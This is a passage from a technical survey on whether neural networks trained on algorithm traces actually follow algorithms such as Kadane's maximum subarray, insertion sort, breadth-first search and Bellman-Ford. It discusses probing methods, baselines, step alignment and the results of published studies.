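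The 5.63-point gap between FloydNet's two scores may not be due to hints alone, because the networks also differed in depth. Predicting hints takes more memory, so the networks with hints had 8 layers and those without had between 32 and 80. Results were better with hints on six of the thirty tasks, including all four that are dynamic programs in the usual sense, but worse on most of the others. On binary search, accuracy was 94.47% without hints and 24.70% with them. For the maximum subarray, the amount of training data mattered more than hints did. FloydNet scored 68.60% when it trained on the benchmark's fixed set of examples and 86.20% with an unlimited supply of new ones. It scored 99.90% at the training length, so nearly all of its remaining errors come from longer arrays.

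Yu and colleagues also decoded the network's internal states layer by layer on this task and compared them with the intermediate values of Kadane's algorithm. In their illustration, the network updates the best subarray as each new number comes in, much as the algorithm does. They say this is consistent with a computation that updates a state but does not establish that the network faithfully runs the algorithm. Their comparison is the closest thing to a published check of whether a network's states follow Kadane's algorithm, but they did not intervene on those states to test whether the network uses them.

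The highest score in the table, 87.86%, comes from *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026). It is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 87.06% to 89.01%. This network also keeps a state for every pair, but it learned from answers alone, so nothing in its training rewarded a correct current sum. It runs its processing loop eight times, even for an array of 64 entries, so it can't be handling one entry per loop. Its eight states therefore have no natural pairing with the 64 rows of Kadane's table.

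This network averages 97.04% over all thirty tasks, but the maximum subarray is still one of its harder ones. It scores lower only on depth-first search and optimal search trees. Mohsenvand also tried supplying the recurrence as a fixed program in a related network, for the maximum subarray and two other dynamic programs, and all seven models gave exact answers. When the network instead had to learn which items the program should combine, starting from random weights, it scored 45.95% on the maximum subarray. The difficulty on this task thus seems to lie in learning the recurrence, since the network gives exact answers when the recurrence is supplied.

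## How are the two sequences of states compared?

The comparison involves six tasks. For Kadane's algorithm they look like this:

1. Choose the variables. These are the current sum and the best sum, plus the positions of the two runs if the network has to return endpoints.
2. Choose where in the network to look, such as one node's vector, or a transformer's vector at position t after a certain layer.
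3. Align the steps, which means deciding which hidden state goes with which row of the trace.
4. Decode a value from each hidden state.
5. Score the decoded values against the trace, and work out what a simple rule would score without the network.
6. Repeat the test on arrays longer than any in training.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats each alignment, or way of assigning an algorithm's variables to places in a network, as a separate hypothesis, and searches through many. The more places and alignments researchers try, the more likely one is to match by chance, so every baseline needs the same number of tries. Even when the match is good, researchers need to intervene on the network to show that it uses the values.

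### What simple rules score on the running example

After the first entry, Kadane's algorithm makes eight choices on the running example, to extend the run or to restart it. Only two of the eight are restarts, so a rule that always answers "extend" scores 75%. The best sum stays unchanged in four of the eight steps, so copying its last value scores 50%. Other rules do about as well:

| Rule | What it predicts | Overall score | Score on the informative steps |
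|---|---|---|---|
| Always "extend" | extend or restart | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 restarts |
| Copy the last value | best sum | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 changes |
| Add each entry, never restart | change in the current sum | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 restarts |
| Copy all the hints, move the index on by one | six hints | 28 of 48 | 0 of 20 changes other than the index |

The copying rules need the correct previous values, which teacher forcing supplies. In a rollout, copying the best sum would repeat the initial -2 and be wrong at all eight steps. A score of 50% is therefore better than copying in a rollout, but not under teacher forcing.

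The third rule is the most worrying because it amounts to a different algorithm. It keeps a running total of the whole array, which is -2, -1, -4, 0, -1, 1, 2, -3, 1 in the running example. The correlation between this total and the true current sum is 0.91. From the fourth entry on, the two differ by exactly 4, and a probe can correct for a constant difference. A researcher who reported only the correlation could easily conclude that a network runs Kadane's algorithm when it never restarts the sum.

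*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) shows the same problem in a recurrent network with 15 hidden units that had learned to evaluate expressions such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", one word at a time. After the word "three", a method that works out each bracket separately would hold -1, while a method that keeps a running result for the whole expression would hold 6. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, linear probes reached a correlation of 0.95 for the running result and 0.52 for the bracket method, so the running result is the better description. But the decoded values changed at every word, whereas the true running result often stayed the same for several words and then jumped, a mismatch that cannot be seen from the high correlation.

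Another baseline is an algorithm with a deliberate fault. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) compared a network trained to run Bellman-Ford with three faulty versions of the algorithm. One compared single edges instead of whole distances, another multiplied the distances by a constant, and the last added noise to them. The network's final predictions agreed best with the correct algorithm, but they were also close to the scaled and noisy versions, so final predictions alone would not have separated the correct algorithm from those two very clearly.

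For Kadane's algorithm, the score for always answering "extend" also rises with the length of the array. The algorithm restarts at an entry when every run ending just before it has a negative sum. Suppose the entries are independent and come from a continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. The probability of a restart after k entries is then C(2k, k)/4^k, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. The probability is 0.50 at the second entry, 0.20 at the ninth and 0.07 at the 64th. "Extend" is right for about 77% of all the choices in arrays of 16 entries and 87% in arrays of 64. A decoder could therefore get worse at finding restarts and still score higher on the longer arrays.

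Researchers should score restarts and extensions separately, and do the same for steps where the best sum changes and steps where it doesn't. They need both scores in each pair, since always answering "restart" finds every restart but gets every extension wrong. Rare steps, such as restarts, also provide most of the evidence about which algorithm is running, because Kadane's algorithm and a plain running total do the same thing on an extension.

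### Hint decoders, probes and control tasks

A network trained on hints already has a decoder for each hint, so the easiest measure is each decoder's accuracy at every step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this for insertion sort, measuring one representative hint at each of 15 transitions. The hint loss trains the network to make each value readable, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network needs the value for its answer. Low accuracy may just mean that the decoder was poorly trained, in which case a new probe might recover the value from the same hidden state.

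A linear probe predicts a value as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It would read the current sum from the exact ReLU network described earlier without error, because that sum is s(t) - n(t), one unit's activation minus another's. Some networks encode values nonlinearly, as *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found for the regression weights in late layers of transformers trained on regression. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can recover values like these.

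It can also compute them from stored entries, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for a way to detect this. Kadane's algorithm doesn't demand a powerful probe, because the current sum after three entries is

c(3) = x(3) + ReLU(x(2) + ReLU(x(1))),

and each further entry adds one more ReLU. Even a linear probe gets most of the way on short arrays. After two entries, c(2) = x(2) + max(0, x(1)), and the best linear guess is x(2) + x(1)/2 plus a constant. If the entries follow a normal distribution around zero, this guess accounts for 93% of the variance in c(2), with no restart rule anywhere in the network or the probe. So it is worth fitting the same probe to the raw entries, and to an untrained network, before interpreting its score on the trained one.

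Hewitt and Liang's own remedy was the control task. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model. Then they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these. A probe can do this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

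| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but lost most of the selectivity. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

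There are two good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task tests only whether a probe can memorise, because the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the network had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as on the probe.

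The lookup-table objection matters more for Kadane's algorithm, where a probe might compute the sums itself from stored entries. A control with random tags wouldn't detect this. A better control might be to train the same kind of probe to predict the smallest sum of a run ending at t. Finding the largest sum doesn't require this value, but the value is just as hard to compute from stored entries, because it is the same problem with every sign reversed. If probes recover the smallest and largest sums equally well, they are probably computing both from the stored entries.

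Many studies now use a looser control, training probes on shuffled labels. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied looped transformers, which pass their hidden state through the same block of layers several times. The networks received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. Because every node along the way is known, the researchers could train a linear probe for each hop at each layer. Control probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19% accuracy, where guessing gives 6.25%. This suggests that the real probes weren't relying on accidental patterns, but it doesn't rule out that they walked the cycle themselves. Shuffled labels follow no rule that could carry over to new prompts, so even a probe powerful enough to do that would perform badly on them. The stronger evidence against that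 possibility is that the probes were linear and that their accuracy on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance.

### Applying the final decoder early

Another way to read a hidden state is to stop the network partway and apply its own output decoder. This avoids training a probe, which could learn the task itself. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used this method on insertion sort and found that many intermediate states decoded to a sorted list long before the algorithm would have finished.

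A network that follows Kadane's algorithm should give the endpoints 2 and 2 when stopped after the third entry, and 4 and 7 after the seventh. An answer of 4 and 7 after three steps would mean the network had used entries the algorithm hasn't read yet. But this test can't check the current sum, since the decoder never outputs it.

A value can also be present in a form that the output decoder doesn't pick up. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' networks, the output decoder tracked the walk closely and never gave more than 10% of its probability to nodes the walk had already passed, but linear probes could still decode those nodes for about two more loops. For each loop count, the early output followed every hop in only one of the trained networks, while on four-hop walks probes could decode every hop in most of them. So a failed early readout is weak evidence that the value is missing.

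### Which hidden state goes with which step?

A looped network may complete more or less than one step of the algorithm per loop. Sesodia and colleagues measured the pace on walks of eight hops, counting a node as decodable once the probe's accuracy exceeded the control's by 0.5. With 16 loops available, two of three networks advanced about one hop per loop and finished by the twelfth loop. With eight loops, the networks took about two loops for the first hop and caught up later by completing two hops in one loop. With four loops, they completed several hops in each. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found similar variety on a similar task. With eight loops for eight steps, some readouts advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two, and with six loops the pace was irregular.

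The comparison needs some freedom in how it aligns the network's states with the algorithm's. If a network handled two entries of the running example per loop, its best sums should be 1, 4, 5 and 6, from rows 2, 4, 6 and 8. We would have no reason to expect it to hold the values in between, and the comparison would have half as many rows. A network can also lag behind the algorithm, as the exact three-unit network does by one step.

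But more freedom in the comparison makes matches easier to find, including false ones. For example, a method unrelated to Kadane's could find the largest single entry, then the largest sum of any run of up to two entries, then up to three, and so on. FloydNet would have the capacity for something like this. On the running example, the method's first six values are 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6. Kadane's best sums from the fourth entry to the ninth are the same, so if the researcher allows a shift of three steps, six values in a row match.

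Reversing the array shows that the match was a coincidence. The method based on run length gives the same values, because reversing an array doesn't change the sums of its runs. Kadane's best sums become 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, and no shift can match these to the other method's values, which include a 5. In general, it is safer to choose the alignment on one set of arrays and score it unchanged on others. It also helps to compare the current sum, which rises and falls, because a value that never decreases on its way to the answer is much easier to match.

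In Mirjanić and colleagues' Bellman-Ford results, the network's final accuracy was about 93%, but a scorer who picked the best step for each node would report about 99%. Nearly all the nodes that the network got wrong at the end had been right at some earlier step, and only about 1% of all nodes were never right. The true algorithm never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so those later changes are real errors. In a separate test, the researchers forced the network to run for fewer steps than the algorithm needs, and its accuracy fell sharply. Extra steps reduced accuracy less. This supports matching each network step to one round of the algorithm, since a network that had finished early should have stayed accurate when stopped early.

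Longer inputs also usually contain larger numbers, which can themselves reduce accuracy. When Mirjanić and colleagues tested on sparser graphs, where paths are longer, accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. It recovered when they scaled the edge lengths down, so the drop came from the size of the distances. The same check would work for Kadane's algorithm, because dividing every entry by four doesn't change where the algorithm restarts. If the decoded trace then becomes accurate again, the errors came from how the network or the probe handled large sums, not from the number of steps.

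### Comparing layers with an algorithm's successive estimates

The most developed use of flexible alignment is in research on in-context regression. A transformer receives pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule, then a new x, and must predict the matching y without changing its weights. Many algorithms solve this by improving an estimate step by step, so researchers compare the predictions available at successive layers with an algorithm's successive estimates.

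*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) compared one layer of simplified attention with one step of gradient descent on the estimate. Each task had ten examples with ten input numbers. The researchers tuned the step size on 10,000 tasks, then compared the two methods on another 10,000. Both the predictions and their sensitivity to changes in the new x agreed almost perfectly. The stronger evidence is that the agreement held for inputs outside the training range, and that averaging the trained weights with those of a hand-built gradient-descent layer did not increase the error.

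The evidence was weaker for deeper networks. A five-layer network did better than five steps of gradient descent and matched only a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. This match required tuning two numbers per layer, ten in all. Averaging the weights increased the error this time.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued for a different algorithm, Newton's method. The two are easiest to compare when there is just one weight to estimate. Write S for the sum of the squared inputs and T for the sum of the products xy, so that the right answer is T/S. The updates are

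gradient descent: w(k+1) = w(k) - η(S·w(k) - T), starting from w(0) = 0;

Newton's method: M(k+1) = 2M(k) - S·M(k)², with the estimate w = M(k)·T.

Here η is the step size, and M(k) is an approximation to 1/S. Gradient descent multiplies the relative error by 1 - ηS at every step, while Newton's method squares it. Suppose that 1 - ηS is 0.5 and that Newton's method starts with M equal to η. Its errors are then 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039, the same as those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Every estimate of Newton's method is also an estimate of gradient descent, so with a free alignment both would match a Newton-like network perfectly, and only the spacing of the matched steps could distinguish them.

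Fu and colleagues relied on this spacing. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 weights and up to 40 examples, and fitted a new output layer to each of its layers. For each layer, they found the step at which each algorithm's errors were most similar to the network's. Between layers 3 and 9, the best-matching step rose by about three per layer for Newton's method and exponentially for gradient descent. They also tried inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, which slows gradient descent badly. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, while the network still matched 21 steps of Newton's method.

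This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the network uses Newton's method specifically. BFGS, which also uses the curvature of the error, showed a similar linear trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some method of this kind. They proved that a transformer can run k Newton steps in k + 8 layers. A 12-layer network built that way could run only four steps, but the trained network matched 21, so it must reach its estimates some other way.

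Two networks can also agree on ordinary inputs and differ elsewhere. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered examples in the prompt to force a chosen wrong prediction. Alterations that worked against one step of gradient descent mostly failed on standard transformers. Alterations also transferred poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares, the exact solution that earlier work had said transformers compute, and even between larger transformers that differed only in their random starting point. For Kadane's algorithm, the equivalent would be to search for arrays on which the sums decoded from the network are wrong, and check whether any proposed variant of the algorithm is wrong on the same arrays.

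Similarity scores also need baselines here. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined a claim that language models learn from examples in a prompt much as they would from gradient descent on their own weights. On one measure, an untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets, although it could not learn from examples. The original version of that measure rescaled the activations before subtracting their starting values, which left part of the starting values in both changes it compared. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on that version.

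The question is still open in 2026. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that deeper layers align with later estimates of standard solvers on a nonlinear version of the task. But *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer trained to imitate gradient descent can learn a normalised version instead. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a small trained transformer had about the same error as four steps of gradient descent, but it appears to have too few layers to run four steps.

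## Do networks trained on an algorithm's steps follow them?

Networks trained on an algorithm's steps usually follow them for only part of the run, if at all. Researchers have tested networks trained on insertion sort, breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. Most of the networks departed from the recorded steps, including some whose answers were nearly perfect. The main exceptions are Bellman-Ford networks whose architecture already contains much of the algorithm.

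### Insertion sort

The benchmark's version of insertion sort puts one more entry in its place at every step, so a list of 16 entries takes 15 steps. The list is in order before the last step only if its last entry is the largest, a 1 in 16 chance. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS network on insertion sort and tested it on 64 lists of this length. The algorithm itself had five of the lists in order at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

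They then applied the network's output decoder after each step, as if the run had ended there:

| After step | Lists that decode as sorted | Lists the algorithm has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 64 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 of 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 of 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 of 64 | 0 |

Lucky inputs can't explain this. After three steps, insertion sort has ordered the first four entries and hasn't touched the other twelve. The chance that the whole list is in order at that point is 4!/16!, or about one in 870 billion.

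Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss fluctuated and barely improved. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also tracked the accuracy of one hint, which stayed low throughout. They conclude that the network learned a shortcut to the sorted list and largely ignored the hints.

However, a thousand training steps is short, since other studies of the same benchmark use 10,000 or more. The output loss may be easier to reduce, and the hint loss might have fallen with more training.

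The early readings also depend on a decoder that had only worked on final states. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this, and add that an early sorted list doesn't show which other sorting method the network uses. There may be a more serious problem, because this decoder can do a lot of sorting itself. For every pair of entries i and j, it scores how likely j is to come just before i in the sorted list, and i then points to the j with the highest score. Suppose the score is x(j) when x(j) is smaller than x(i), and very low otherwise. Each entry then points to the largest value below its own. In the list [5, 2, 9, 4], the 5 would point to the 4 and the 9 would point to the 5. For this to work, the hidden state only has to hold the original numbers.

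One result suggests that decoders do this. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained the pointer graph network on insertion sort without hints. A plain list gives this network no links to send messages along, so the entries exchanged no messages and the network could compare them only in the decoder. It still chose the right predecessor for 68.77% of entries in lists of 64.

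So the decoder may be sorting half the lists itself at step 4, from a hidden state that has reached a suitable form, rather than reading out lists the network has already sorted. The earlier steps must contribute something, because the same decoder succeeded on only five lists at step 2. But under either explanation, the sorted list doesn't depend on the gradual ordering that defines insertion sort.

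### Earlier doubts about hints

Mahdavi and colleagues questioned hints on broader evidence. They compared the published scores of the benchmark's three main networks with scores from rerunning the same networks without hints. The scores below are for inputs larger than those in training, averaged over all thirty algorithms.

| Network | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms with a higher score without hints |
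|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing between all nodes | 51.02% | 60.04% | 22 of 30 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.31% | 57.02% | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.69% | 49.53% | 16 of 30 |

If hints had taught these networks the algorithms' rules, the hints should have helped most on larger inputs, where rules that only suit small inputs fail. Mahdavi and colleagues also trained networks on only some of the hints for depth-first search. Accuracy rose as they removed hints, but it never exceeded the accuracy of training without hints.

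These scores measure final answers, so they are weak evidence about the steps in between. Another of their experiments shows that a high score without hints isn't a sign of a faithful algorithm either. It tested finding bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of a graph. One of their networks scored 98.69% on the benchmark's test graphs, where bridges mostly lie on chains that hang off one connected block. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two well-connected blocks. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joins the blocks, so it is a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joins them, so the first is no longer a bridge. The network got both graphs right in seven pairs, or 0.7%, where guessing would give 25%.

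*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compares two networks trained on insertion sort, one with hints and one without. On lists of 64 entries, it compares each network's predictions after every step with that network's own final output. The network without hints had almost all of its final output within the first few steps, which suggests that it was handling the entries in parallel. The network with hints kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, but struggled to learn how the pointers it predicted along the way related to its output. This relation is trivial in insertion sort, since the last set of recorded pointers is the answer.

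Their explanation is that a network may learn the hints as a separate task. This is plausible because no term in the training loss requires the answer to come from the hints. The hidden state has 128 numbers per entry, so a network could use some to predict the hints and others to work out the answer.

The sequential order in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's hint-trained network is slightly at odds with the later result of Mylonas and Spyropoulos. The two studies used different measures, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained a stronger type of network for ten times as long. More training on hints may therefore bring a network closer to the recorded order, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

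Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also found a flaw in the usual comparison between networks with and without hints. Feeding the predicted hints back in at each step amounts to an extra round of computation, and removing the hints normally removes this round too. They kept the round but didn't train it to match the hints, and they dropped position numbers where the answer doesn't need them. These changes raised the insertion-sort score without hints from 77.29% to 90.67%, compared with 75.28% for the ordinary hint-trained network. When they gave the new network the step counts of four different sorting algorithms, its score stayed between 89.66% and 91.05%. Bubble sort needs far more steps than insertion sort, so this network evidently wasn't following either of them.

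Hints can still be useful. Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate method in the same comparison, uses them to teach the network which parts of the input don't matter at the current step. It reached 92.70% on insertion sort.

### Comparing trained networks with a compiled one

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) showed that, for two graph algorithms, networks with the same architecture as the trained ones can run the algorithm exactly. It built these reference networks by neural compilation, which sets a network's weights directly from a program, without training.

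They used graph attention networks, in which each node gives each neighbour an attention weight that sets how much it takes from that neighbour. The compiled Bellman-Ford network stores four numbers per node: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, its predecessor and its own label. At each step, each node attends to the reached neighbour for which distance plus edge length is smallest. If one neighbour is at distance 2 along an edge of length 5 and another is at distance 3 along an edge of length 1, the totals are 7 and 4, so the node takes its values from the second. The network needs only about 500 weights.

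They then trained networks in the usual way, with at least 128 runs for the main results, and tested them on larger graphs:

| Algorithm | With traces, average | With traces, best run | Without traces, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.82% | 99.71% | 98.74% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.59% | 92.24% | 90.14% |
| Depth-first search | 11.82% | 21.04% | 16.49% |

All three averages are higher without traces. The gaps for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford may partly come from slightly different settings in some of the runs with traces. On depth-first search, by contrast, networks score about 99% at the sizes they trained on but almost completely fail on larger graphs.

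Depth-first search has longer and more complicated traces than breadth-first search, so Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether this explained its lower score. The breadth-first score was still 92.90% after they lengthened the traces by adding one neighbour at a time, and the depth-first score was still 11.66% after they cut the traces down to predecessors and visited nodes. They hypothesize that training works best for algorithms that can do much of their work in parallel. Breadth-first search can expand all the nodes at its frontier at once, while depth-first search has to finish one branch before it can determine where to go next.

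Saldyt and Kambhampati proposed two scores for how faithfully a trained network follows an algorithm. Trace accuracy is the share of the algorithm's intermediate values that the network predicts correctly. Attention accuracy measures how well the network's attention matches the algorithm's choices. A network could score well on the first and badly on the second if it computed the right distances but used the wrong neighbours.

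The trained networks predicted traces well only early in a run. Their attention barely resembled the algorithm's at the start and then moved further away. Even the networks trained on breadth-first search soon mispredicted which nodes the search had reached, although nearly all their final answers were correct. Across training runs, neither trace accuracy nor attention similarity was strongly related to the score on final answers. Picking the network with the most accurate final answers is therefore not a good way to find one that follows the algorithm.

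Saldyt and Kambhampati raise the possibility that the decoder is partly responsible for the errors in the predicted traces. A network that answers breadth-first search almost perfectly has probably kept track of which nodes it has reached, and the decoder may be failing to convert that internal record into a trace. Training a new probe on the same hidden states would help to test this. They also note that the decoders do a surprising amount of the computation. Some of them add edge information to a node's values and take a maximum, which is close to a Bellman-Ford step.

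Trace accuracy could fall during a rollout because of one early error that carries forward or because the network learned a rule that is wrong throughout. Running the same network with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous state at each step, would distinguish these cases.

Attention accuracy doesn't depend on the decoder, but the network's architecture can lower it. In the standard architecture, edge lengths affect which neighbour a node attends to but not the values it receives, so the network has no natural way to add up distances. Saldyt and Kambhampati gave the network a direct route for edge lengths, and the Bellman-Ford average rose from 86.59% to 90.67%. In tiny networks with four numbers per node, the same change and a small adjustment to the attention raised it from 38.97% to 74.38%. Some of the unfaithfulness may therefore arise because the architecture makes the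 textbook method awkward to carry out.

But the architecture can't be the whole explanation, because it can run the algorithm with compiled weights. When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to just over 80%, and accuracy varied widely with the order of the training examples.

### Bellman-Ford in a better-suited network

Mirjanić and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about Bellman-Ford in 2023. Their network takes the maximum over incoming messages, and they removed every other nonlinear operation. Bellman-Ford takes a minimum, which is equivalent to a maximum with the signs reversed, so the network's basic step is close to the algorithm's. As the previous section described, the network agreed better with the true algorithm than with three faulty versions, and stopping it early made it much less accurate.

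They also mapped how the hidden state moves during a run. For each graph and step, they reduced the hidden state to a vector of 128 numbers, then looked for the few directions that account for most of the variation. Three directions covered 96.4% of it. If the variation were spread evenly over all 128 directions, three would cover 2.3%. The hidden state moved a long way in the first few steps and hardly at all from about the fifth step on.

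The most interesting part used groups of graphs on which the algorithm makes identical choices. Give each node u any number h(u), and change the length of every edge from u to v to

w(u, v) + h(u) - h(v).

Along a path, the numbers for all the nodes in between cancel, so every path from the source s to u changes by the same amount, h(s) - h(u). Whichever path was shorter before is still shorter. The algorithm picks the same predecessors at every step, although the distances differ. In the network, the runs for each such group formed a clearly separate cluster.

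We would expect this from a network that follows Bellman-Ford, but we might also expect it from one that uses another shortest-path method, because graphs in the same group share their final predecessors as well as their intermediate ones. A sharper test would use graphs with the same answer but different traces, and check whether the network's internal states for those graphs stay distinct until the algorithm finishes.

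The network tended to go wrong when two paths had similar lengths. Mirjanić and colleagues also tested a stronger type of network, which made the same kind of mistake. In one example, it had the right predecessor for every node it had reached before the last step, then switched three of them to other predecessors. The competing distances were 1.69 and 1.60 for one node, 1.41 and 1.45 for another, and 1.79 and 1.71 for the third. Mirjanić and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the network's use of the maximum, because training adjusts only the largest message, even when another is almost as large. The network seems to follow an imprecise version of the right algorithm, not a different one.

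The best evidence that training can find an algorithm also concerns Bellman-Ford. *MINAR* recovered the expected computation from a trained network that takes minima. But when the same type of network learned breadth-first search alongside Bellman-Ford, it based its breadth-first answers on the shortest-path distances. This gives correct answers without following the steps of breadth-first search, because a node with a finite distance is one that the search can reach.

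### Networks that get every training step right

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* that even perfect hint accuracy in training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right rule. The failures described so far could all have happened because the networks hadn't learned the hints well enough. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied breadth-first search, where the hint is the set of nodes reached so far and each step extends it by one hop. Their 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and 99% were no more than five hops deep.

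They trained the same network 23 times and tested it on chains of densely connected groups of nodes, the longest with 1,024 nodes and an average depth of 77 hops. Six of the 23 networks failed, although all six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. These networks were exact for a number of steps and then marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One first marked nodes too early at step 16 and had marked every node in the graph by step 17.

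All 23 networks were exact on mazes up to 403 hops deep, so depth alone didn't cause the failures. The networks also receive each node's number of neighbours, which breadth-first search doesn't need. This number is small in a maze and large in a dense group. Fixing it at a typical value made the six networks exact again, while raising it made them fail sooner. One of them failed after 48 steps with the input at 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after two steps at 3.0.

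The fault built up in the hidden state. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset that state to zero every four steps while keeping the set of reached nodes, and five of the six networks recovered. The sixth failed too early for the reset to help. The algorithm's next step depends only on the current set of reached nodes, so anything else the hidden state carries forward is unnecessary and can do harm. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) had already criticised the standard design for passing this extra history from step to step.

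All six networks would have passed a check limited to the training distribution. This makes the result more worrying than a poor hint score, which at least shows the researcher that something is wrong.

### What this predicts for Kadane's algorithm

For the maximum-subarray task, no published study appears to have reported hint accuracy step by step, counted early answers, or compared a trained network with a compiled one. Results for other algorithms do support some guesses about Kadane's.

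The parallel-learning hypothesis predicts that a network would avoid Kadane's algorithm if it could. The algorithm has to take the entries one at a time, but the problem itself doesn't require this. Four numbers are enough to summarise any block of entries: its total T, the best sum P of a run that starts at its first entry, the best sum S of a run that ends at its last entry, and the best sum B of any run inside it. Two neighbouring blocks combine as follows:

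T = T1 + T2

P = max(P1, T1 + P2)

S = max(S2, S1 + T2)

B = max(B1, B2, S1 + P2)

In the running example, the block [4, -1] has T = 3, P = 4, S = 3 and B = 4, and for [2, 1] all four numbers are 3. Combining the two blocks gives B = max(4, 3, 3 + 3) = 6, which is the answer for the whole array. The blocks double in size with each round, so 64 entries take six rounds. A network that worked this way would match the answers of Kadane's algorithm without needing to compute most of the algorithm's current sums.

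Hints might keep a network closer to Kadane's method than they did for insertion sort. The maximum subarray was one of the few tasks on which Yu and colleagues got better results from FloydNet with hints, although the versions with and without hints also differed in depth. In the comparison by Mahdavi and colleagues, the pointer graph network loses all its links between entries when it has no hints, so its drop from 65.23% with hints to 15.45% without reveals little about whether it learned from the steps. The network that always connects every pair of entries scored about the same either way, 20.30% with hints and 21.65% without.

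The output decoder is also less likely to compute the answer itself here than it is for sorting, where it compares entries in pairs and could work out much of the order. For the maximum subarray, it has to mark one entry as the start of the best run and one as the end, so the hidden state must already encode which entries these are. An early correct answer would therefore be better evidence of a shortcut than it was for insertion sort.

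"Early" needs a different definition for Kadane's algorithm, though. Insertion sort almost always needs its last step, but Kadane's algorithm has its final answer as soon as the best run ends. In the running example, the best run ends at step 7 of 9, so the right endpoints would be a sign of a shortcut only if they appeared before step 7, such as at step 4.

A low score on long arrays doesn't prove that a network failed to learn the recurrence. The benchmark labels entry i of n with the position (i - 1)/n, so neighbouring entries are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in the usual test. A network that had learned to find the previous entry by subtracting 1/16 from the current position would then add the wrong numbers in the test, even if it applied Kadane's rule perfectly. When Mahdavi and colleagues mixed random positions into training, one network's score on this task rose from 26.60%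 to 47.85%.

The Bellman-Ford errors suggest looking for mistakes where the current sum from the previous step is close to zero. If that sum is -0.01, extending the run instead of restarting changes the new sum by only 0.01 but leaves the start of the run in the wrong place. A network that follows the right rule but compares numbers slightly imprecisely should therefore make most of its restart errors near zero. Errors spread evenly over all restarts would point to a different rule.

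The breadth-first failures suggest testing long stretches without a restart. In a training array of 16 entries, the current sum can cover at most 16 entries, so perfect hint accuracy on such arrays wouldn't show what happens when the sum covers 40 entries. A researcher could group the errors by the number of steps since the last restart. Because long stretches also tend to produce large sums, the researcher could repeat the test with larger entries.

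## Does the network use the state that was decoded from it?

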